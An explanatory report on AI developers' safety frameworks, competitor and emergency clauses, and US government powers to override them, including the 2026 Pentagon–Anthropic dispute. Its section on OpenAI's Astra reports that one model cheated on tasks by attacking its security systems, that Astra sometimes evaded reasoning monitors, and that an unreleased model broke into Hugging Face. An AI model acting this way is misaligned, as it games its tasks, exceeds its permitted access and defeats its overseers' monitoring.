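# How AI developers might suspend their own safety commitments in a claimed emergency

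## What are AI safety commitments, and what does it mean to suspend one?

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will handle dangerous capabilities in the models they build. The most important ones come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of these companies has published its promises in a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and the safeguards each one requires.

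Anthropic issued its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, OpenAI and other companies pledged to publish such frameworks. Google DeepMind was on its third version by September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer should strengthen its safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists nine companies with such thresholds, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

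Suspending a commitment means setting it aside temporarily while it formally stays in place. A developer might want to do this because a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards, or because a government at war wants a system immediately. States have faced the same temptation for much longer, and constitutional scholars have studied what happens when they do suspend their commitments. Their work is partly useful for understanding AI developers.

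### From test to release: the case of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The company is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and during development for a model that reaches Critical, meaning one that could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

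Staff first run automated tests. If a model reaches a preset score, it may have crossed a threshold. If the result is unclear, staff can order slower work, such as attacks by human experts. They then judge the evidence as a whole and decide which threshold applies. In a second report, they describe what safeguards are in place and how well those safeguards work.

OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company tightened security around the model, set up monitors to read its written-out reasoning, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

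Further tests led OpenAI to place Astra at the Critical level on September 1, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). It was the first model OpenAI had placed there. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included some of those flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. With experts directing the assessment, it also built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

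OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that it had sufficiently minimized the risk and released Astra on September 3. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, also reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers told it to.

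That decision was a matter of judgment. The framework doesn't specify how many harmful requests a model must refuse. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and what score counts as passing, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who is deciding, even when there is no emergency.

### Who decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models, which is published every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with training and release. They must promptly share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in who sits on the board.

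If a decision to go ahead rests largely on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic's board must also approve any change to the policy itself. The company must consult the Trust on these changes, but the Trust cannot veto them.

OpenAI gives its chief executive more discretion. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. It can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision. Changes to the framework follow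 the same process as release decisions, so leadership can also change a rule it wants an exception from, unless the board intervenes.

### Five ways out of a commitment

A developer can also break a promise without suspending it. If it promised to test every new model and then released one untested to beat a competitor's launch, the rule would still stand and the company would be in breach. Anthropic and OpenAI both have channels for staff to report such breaches. But many promises are too indefinite to break. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that Astra reached that level while the company was still rewriting the framework. This was embarrassing, but it is hard to call it a violation because OpenAI had only stated an expectation.

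Suspension under a clause is different because the policy itself allows the departure. OpenAI's framework has a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. If OpenAI used it, the ordinary standard would stay in the written policy while OpenAI applied a lower one in practice.

An amendment ends the old rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had therefore promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it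 wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason was that a developer who pauses alone may only allow less careful ones to take the lead. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it changed the rule in anticipation of a crisis.

Reinterpretation changes what a commitment requires without changing its wording. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has explicit authority to make judgment calls on what the company's policy means. OpenAI's handling of Astra may be an example of reinterpretation. Its framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical cyber model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and continued the rest. The company has a fair defence, because it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical and was writing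 stricter controls as it went. Still, someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected OpenAI to stop more of the work.

Finally, a government may order a developer to suspend a commitment. For example, a defence ministry with the legal power to do so might instruct a company to supply a model without the filters that block help with cyberattacks. The company's policy may not mention such an exception, but the company did not choose to make it, so accusing it of bad faith would be misplaced. A better-drafted emergency clause would not prevent the order, because the company's policy does not bind the ministry.

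These routes differ in how visible they are. Anyone can compare a commitment's text before and after an amendment, and Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes, but reinterpretation may leave no trace. A developer under pressure will not necessarily choose the most honest route, and a strict rule on suspension could push it toward a less visible one.

### Looser or tighter, claimed or real

An emergency can also lead a developer to strengthen its safeguards. During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which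 a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes new monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Developers rarely need special permission to tighten their safeguards in this way. Anthropic states that its commitments do not stop it from taking further precautions, and OpenAI has a fast track for urgent new risks. Tightening can be expensive, and a needless pause delays useful work, but a developer can usually reverse it. A dangerous model that has escaped or leaked is much harder to get back. The difficult cases are therefore those in which people cite an emergency as a reason to do less, and "suspension" here refers to these cases.

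A claimed emergency is one declared by someone who wants to act on it, and it may not be real. A developer can exaggerate a threat from a rival, or it can miss a real danger in its own laboratory and so claim no emergency. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened. The evidence on Astra, for example, came mainly from OpenAI's own tests. According to Axios, Anthropic was also judging its own models when it said, a few days before OpenAI described its slowdown, that its most capable ones needed no pause so long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed.

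Claims about rivals are even harder to check. Anthropic has made a few commitments that depend on what competitors do, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. A developer may sincerely but wrongly believe that a rival is about to overtake it.

### Borrowed terms

Emergency powers let a government do things in a crisis that it may not do in normal times, such as rule by decree or confine people to their homes. Constitutions often specify who may invoke these powers and on what grounds. An emergency clause in a safety framework would similarly state when and how the developer may suspend a rule.

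Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision. An amendment to the United States Constitution, for example, needs the approval of three-quarters of the states. Anthropic's requirement of board approval is a mild form of entrenchment.

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it, so those who want to keep the power have to argue for it again, and its opponents don't have to act to end it. OpenAI's competitor clause has no such end date.

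Derogation is a lawful, declared and limited departure from a legal obligation during an emergency. The European Convention on Human Rights allows it in war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but a state must notify the Council of Europe and go no further than the situation strictly requires. Some rules, such as the ban on torture, are non-derogable, which means that no emergency justifies suspending them.

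Judicial review is a court's power to decide whether an official act was lawful. It matters in emergencies because judges do not answer to the official who declared the emergency. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

### Where a company is not a state

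Voters can remove a government that abuses an emergency, at least if elections are still held, but most of the people whom a dangerous model might harm have no vote at Anthropic or OpenAI. Shareholders and employees have some influence, and Anthropic promises to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 members of staff. That is a real check, though the staff depend on the company for their livelihoods.

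The commitments are also mostly voluntary. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework", and a company is usually free to withdraw a promise it made voluntarily. The law has begun to change this. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under a California statute and European Union rules. But it keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, and those extra promises are likely to be the most at risk in a crisis.

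The biggest difference between governments and AI developers here is competition. A government that respects its constitution in a crisis normally remains the government, but a developer that keeps its safeguards can lose customers and researchers to a competitor with weaker ones, and its restraint may then protect nobody. Anthropic relied on this argument when it rewrote its policy. The argument is serious, but it is an awkward basis for a temporary exception, because wars and epidemics end, whereas competition is normal for AI developers. A company that treats competition as an emergency will have trouble saying when the emergency is over.

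## What do developers' policies allow in an emergency?

Anthropic's first safety framework, which took effect in September 2023, contained an explicit emergency clause. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but said it could envisage a "substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case where a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it, and where AI would be useful for the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with government authorities, and would make its case to the public "to the extent possible".

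The clause is no longer in force, but it resembles a constitutional emergency power more closely than anything that replaced it. The exceptions in more recent policies mostly concern competitors.

### Anthropic's 2023 clause

The rogue-state example sets a high bar, which a competitor with careless safeguards would not meet. A footnote elsewhere in the policy also directly ruled out a rival's dangerous model as an excuse for Anthropic to have one. When Anthropic assessed the danger of a model, it left other companies' language models out of the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom".

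The condition that AI be useful for the defence is the most careful part, because it connects the exception to the threat. If a hostile state were close to producing an AI-designed virus, Anthropic could have argued for quickly training a stronger model that might help develop a vaccine, but not for releasing a chatbot without filters, which would do nothing to stop the state. The condition is still fairly weak, because AI only had to be "helpful". Anthropic did not have to show that a model with its usual safeguards would have been too slow or too limited for the job.

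Anthropic introduced the example with "such as", though, so it doesn't define an extreme emergency. Under that wording, the company could also have called a pandemic or an attack on the power grid an extreme emergency.

Consultation is also a limited safeguard, because Anthropic did not specify which authorities it would consult or what it would do if they objected. A government that badly wants a powerful model for its own defence would not give neutral advice. The qualification on publicity is easier to defend, since evidence about a rogue state's AI programme would probably be classified, but Anthropic would have decided for itself how much it was possible to publish.

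It is unclear whether the clause described a suspension or an amendment. The clause appears under Anthropic's commitment to an update process, which required board approval and publication before any change took effect. This placement suggests that Anthropic would have rewritten the policy before loosening anything. But the phrase "emergency response" suggests a temporary measure, after which the old rules would apply again. Anthropic set no time limit and did not promise to restore its safeguards, so even a suspension could have lasted indefinitely.

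Anthropic also did not exempt any rule from the clause. The phrase "these restrictions" covered everything in the policy, including the protection of model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Relaxing that protection while a rogue state was racing to build dangerous AI would make little sense, because the state would be among the most likely thieves. Security against theft would have been a good candidate for a non-derogable rule, one that cannot be suspended even in an emergency.

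Anthropic set itself stricter requirements for emergencies that called for tighter safeguards than for those that led it to loosen them. If it discovered that a model already in use was more dangerous than its tests had shown, it promised to stop supplying new customers and check whether existing uses posed a serious risk. In such a "safety emergency" it would add safeguards quickly, then carry out a detailed post-mortem and change the policy to prevent a repeat, but it promised no such review after loosening safeguards in an emergency.

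*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 clause as a precursor to the competitor clause that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 and has since replaced. But the two clauses rest on different arguments. In 2023, Anthropic imagined loosening its rules to help stop a dangerous actor. Under the later clause, it could lower its safeguards because its contribution to the total risk would be small. A developer can make that argument whenever a rival is careless, even if lowering its safeguards helps nobody.

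### OpenAI's competitor clause

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "Marginal risk", allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires when another frontier developer has built or released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. The situation does not have to be urgent. OpenAI reasons that such a model could raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards achieve. It may lower safeguards only in the same area of capability, so a rival's unprotected biology model would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks.

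OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this, so a forecast that it is about to do so is not enough. OpenAI was stricter on this point than Anthropic, whose competitor clause at the time also covered a rival "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, as Williams and colleagues report. But OpenAI did not explain what evidence it would accept, and outsiders struggle to judge a company's real safeguards.

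Even after confirming the facts, OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that supports this claim.

The condition about overall risk is the most demanding. Suppose a rival's model will help a terrorist with a biological weapon. Williams and colleagues point out that OpenAI could lower its own safeguards without adding risk only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both models together. They think the terrorist probably would gain from using both, because two models can have complementary strengths. The argument that lowering safeguards adds no risk is even weaker for models that might escape human control. If one unsafe model has a 1% chance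 of escaping, a second could double the risk, and several escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

If OpenAI applied this condition honestly, it could probably use the clause only rarely. However, the company itself decides whether the condition is met, and it has not defined a "meaningful" increase.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but that limit depends on the rival. If OpenAI's model refused 90% of requests for dangerous help and the rival's refused 10%, OpenAI could go down to 20% and still be more protective. If the rival later improves its safeguards, OpenAI has to improve its own to stay ahead, which is the closest the clause comes to a duty to restore the original standard. But the rival may never improve, and OpenAI set no date for the exception to end.

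Section 4.3 does not name a decision-maker, so the usual process presumably applies and OpenAI's leadership decides. The section also leaves unclear what OpenAI may do with a model at the Critical level. OpenAI's safeguard guidelines include halting further development of such models, so the company could perhaps argue that a rival's reckless release allowed it to lift the halt.

OpenAI could also accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without invoking section 4.3 or announcing an adjustment. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI assesses this risk by reviewing those models and public evidence about their safeguards, and is not required to confirm its findings rigorously. It promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but may redact or summarise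 it.

Section 4.3 still appears to be in force. OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025. In August 2026 it announced that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the existing thresholds when it placed Astra at the Critical level on September 1. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before major training runs. OpenAI justified Astra's release by citing the strength of the model's safeguards, not its rivals' actions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the slowdown before that release was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

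OpenAI also has less room to use the clause than it did in 2025. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, has no emergency or competitor clause. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

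OpenAI might try to argue that a risk is acceptable because rivals already pose it. Williams and colleagues find European Union rules unclear on whether this is allowed. The EU's code of practice seems to allow comparisons with open models for security measures, but may not for other safeguards. OpenAI can also revise the Frontier Governance Framework and has up to 30 days after a material change to publish it, so in a crisis the public might not learn of a looser rule until a month after the change.

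### Thresholds that move with the competition

Williams and colleagues at GovAI counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The count of six is broad. Williams and colleagues note that only Anthropic and OpenAI gave a justification for the approach, and some of the other companies' wording is quite vague.

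Google DeepMind came closest to a competitor clause. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but could still adjust its recommended security levels, for example if a model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Lowering security in that case is easier to justify than weakening filters would be, because protecting a model from theft achieves little if thieves can get an equally capable one elsewhere.

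Google DeepMind could also adjust the levels, regardless of what its rivals did, if it judged that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweighed the risks. It also argued that some safeguards protect society only if the whole industry adopts them. A company looking for reasons to lower its safeguards could easily cite that argument, although it is not an exception in itself.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Whether a model met that threshold therefore depended partly on what other developers' models could do. If Meta and a rival each had a model that could help a terrorist make the same weapon, Meta's model would not be critical, because the terrorist could use the rival's instead. If the rival used the same definition, its model would not be critical either.

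Meta may not draw this conclusion in practice, and Williams and colleagues find it unclear how the company applies the definition. They describe a similar problem in asbestos cases: when a worker has breathed in asbestos at several mines, each owner can claim that exposure at the other mines would have made the worker ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions hold every owner liable.

Microsoft considered how much a model added to the tools already available, including open-weights models, whose weights anyone can download. Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks depended on whether a model gave "material uplift" beyond public research or existing tools, such as internet search. Other AI models might count as existing tools, but Amazon did not mention them, so Amazon is the weakest of the six cases.

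Under a definition like Meta's, a rule can gradually require less without being suspended. As rivals release more capable models, the baseline rises, and a new model has to be more dangerous to cross the threshold. The developer has no exception to announce or end. A developer can avoid this by tying the baseline to a date, so that rivals' later releases don't affect whether a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI measures the help that a model gives novices with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons uses a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023.

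The policy texts from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon date from 2025, and the companies may have revised them since. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy since February 2026.

### What Anthropic allows now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has no emergency clause, but the company can depart from its safeguards even without an emergency.

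Anthropic describes its safeguards in each Risk Report. It commits to either follow that description or track and report "noteworthy" departures from it, generally in a later Risk Report. It must discuss in that report how departures, including temporary ones, affected overall risk. Anthropic does not need a particular reason for a temporary departure, and the rule on departures does not require anyone's approval. The company also says it should try hard to keep ongoing changes from significantly increasing risk, but this does not cover temporary changes, which may therefore be riskier.

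This arrangement makes sense for minor problems. If a monitoring system fails for a few hours, Anthropic should not need a board meeting to carry on. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late. But the same rule also seems to cover a deliberate decision to switch off a safeguard in a crisis. It is less clear whether the rule covers the safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic has separately promised to maintain or improve those safeguards.

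The public might not learn of a deviation for almost seven months. Up to six months can pass between Risk Reports, and each one describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If the company dropped a safeguard the day after that date, it could wait until the next report to disclose the change. The company may also redact details from the public version because of national security restrictions, although it has promised to disclose that each redaction exists.

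Anthropic has stricter rules for decisions that rest on marginal risk. They apply if it considers the industry-wide risk from AI to be high but still wants to go ahead, partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway. It must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the marginal-risk argument plays a "major role" in the decision, and Anthropic does not specify who decides whether it does.

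The Trust's approval is a real constraint, but the Trust cannot veto changes to the policy, so the board could in principle respond to a refusal by deleting the approval requirement.

Anthropic also makes some of its strictest commitments depend on its competitors. These commitments cover models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about their own models, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their safeguards. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

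Under OpenAI's clause, the company's ordinary standard applies until it confirms that a rival is careless, so the safeguards stay in place when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's commitments to delay, by contrast, apply only once it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful. It has not promised to wait when the evidence is unclear, as evidence about rivals often is. Anthropic therefore has little need for an emergency clause, because its commitments to delay, which would be the hardest to keep in a race with a reckless rival, would probably not apply in one.

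### The exceptions compared

The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are based on the passages that Williams and colleagues quote from the policies in force in October 2025.

| Policy | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Publicity | Time limit | Duty to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: emergency clause | "Extreme emergency", such as a reckless rogue state | Board, if the loosening is an amendment; Anthropic consults government | None stated, though the example involves a likely and imminent catastrophe | Public case "to the extent possible" | None | None |
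| OpenAI, 2025: section 4.3 | Rival builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Not named; normally OpenAI's leadership | Rigorous confirmation | Public acknowledgement and information comparing safeguards | None | Partial: must stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | For example, public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | Not stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
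| Meta, February 2025 | Catastrophe could occur without Meta's model | Not stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 | Existing tools already offer similar help | Not stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic, 2026: deviations | None needed | Not stated | None | Later Risk Report, if noteworthy | None | None |
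| Anthropic, 2026: marginal risk | High industry-wide risk that other developers pose anyway | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and Trust if the argument plays a major role | Written analysis of competitors and benefits | Risk Report, with possible redactions | None, but a new report is due within six months | None |

Anthropic's rule on marginal risk comes closest to having a time limit. The board and the Trust approve a particular Risk Report, and the next report must cover every model that Anthropic has deployed publicly. If the company still relies heavily on the marginal risk argument, it has to ask for their approval again. Anthropic has not explained what would happen to a model already on the market if the board or the Trust refused.

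A duty to restore safeguards would also help more in some cases than in others. OpenAI could turn a filter back on within hours. But if Google DeepMind lowered its security and someone stole a model's weights, or if it released the weights itself, restoring the old security level would not get them back.

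## When can a government override a developer's safety policy?

A developer's safety policy doesn't bind a government, but the government still needs legal authority to override it. In the United States, that authority usually has to come from a statute, and existing statutes make it easier for the government to restrict access to a model than to force a company to remove its safeguards.

The government tried both in 2026. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its model Claude. In June the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

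### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because he feared that a strike would cut off supplies to the troops. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. The Defense Production Act did allow some seizures, but the government considered its procedure too slow for the crisis.

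Judges now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought the president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised an action, weakest when Congress opposed it, and uncertain when Congress had been silent. Truman's power was at its weakest because five years earlier Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. A president who sent agents into a data centre to copy Claude's weights without citing any statute would have uncertain power at best.

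### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies accept government contracts and perform them ahead of other work, if he considers the contracts "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He doesn't have to declare an emergency, and the Act's definition of national defence also covers homeland security and critical infrastructure. Wilfully disobeying is a crime, and a company that has to break other contracts to comply is not liable for damages.

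The Act clearly lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' orders. If Anthropic were short of computing power, the Pentagon could probably require it to serve military users first. It is much less clear whether the government can use the Act to change the product. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a customer who won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage limits are such terms. The government could reply that the regulation is about ordinary commercial terms such as payment, and that a company can't use its own terms to exempt itself from the Act.

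A government's power to override a safety policy may depend on the safeguard. A developer can remove a usage limit just by signing a new contract, while switching off a filter takes some engineering. But if a model has learned in training to refuse certain tasks, the developer might have to train a new one, which is closer to designing a product to the government's specification than to filling an order. The developer could also object that the government was violating the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the training of language models.

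The Act also allows the president to collect information from industry. In 2023 President Joe Biden used this power in an order requiring developers of the largest models to report on their training runs and safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Emergency economic powers and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, but only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents mostly use the Act for sanctions.

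In an AI crisis, a president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop a developer from selling access to its models to a company controlled by a hostile state. The president would struggle to use it to make Anthropic remove a safeguard for the Pentagon, because a contract between an American company and the US government involves no foreign property. The Act also exempts "informational materials" such as publications and films. In 2020, federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of that exemption, and a developer might argue that it also covers a model's answers.

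The Supreme Court narrowed the Act further in February 2026. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held 6–3 that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. It ruled on what the statute allows in an emergency, without deciding whether these emergencies were real. A president who claimed that a few general words in the statute let him redesign an AI model would face the same objection.

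### Export controls

Export controls don't require an emergency. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The department normally writes rules for categories of goods, but it can send a single company an "is informed" letter that requires a licence for a particular product because of how someone might use it.

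Commerce cannot use these controls to make a company supply a model or drop a safeguard, because they restrict only foreign access, at least on paper. Whether they cover the use of a model over the internet is also debatable, since the user receives answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce previously took the view that letting someone use software remotely did not in itself export it. However, a developer would find it difficult to test this in court, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies.

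### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed military users to do things it forbade ordinary customers to do, including offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were in its usage policy, not its safety framework. They were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block prohibited uses.

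In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote the existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

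Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

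Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

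Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no judge had to decide whether the government can use the act to make a developer remove a safeguard. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the government as a customer, and leaving politely did not give it the protection it might have expected.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had designated the company under two separate statutes, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026). A district court in California could hear the challenge to the first designation, but Congress had assigned challenges under the second statute to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

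In California, Judge Rita Lin put the government's measures on hold on March 26. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). She ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. The first statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition.

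She also doubted that the Pentagon believed its own case. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that the company might poison a future version. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

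Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. The government had also given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and she found no evidence that Hegseth had considered less drastic measures, which the statute required him to do.

Anthropic lost one claim that matters for future emergencies. It argued, citing *Youngstown*, that Trump had no power to order every agency to drop its products. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. In *Youngstown*, Truman had taken over private property, whereas Trump was telling his own agencies what to buy. Lin's ruling also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

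The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government and on April 8 refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement "during an active military conflict".

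On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but thought them irrelevant.

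The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views. The judges held that the need for speed justified acting without advance notice and hearing Anthropic afterwards.

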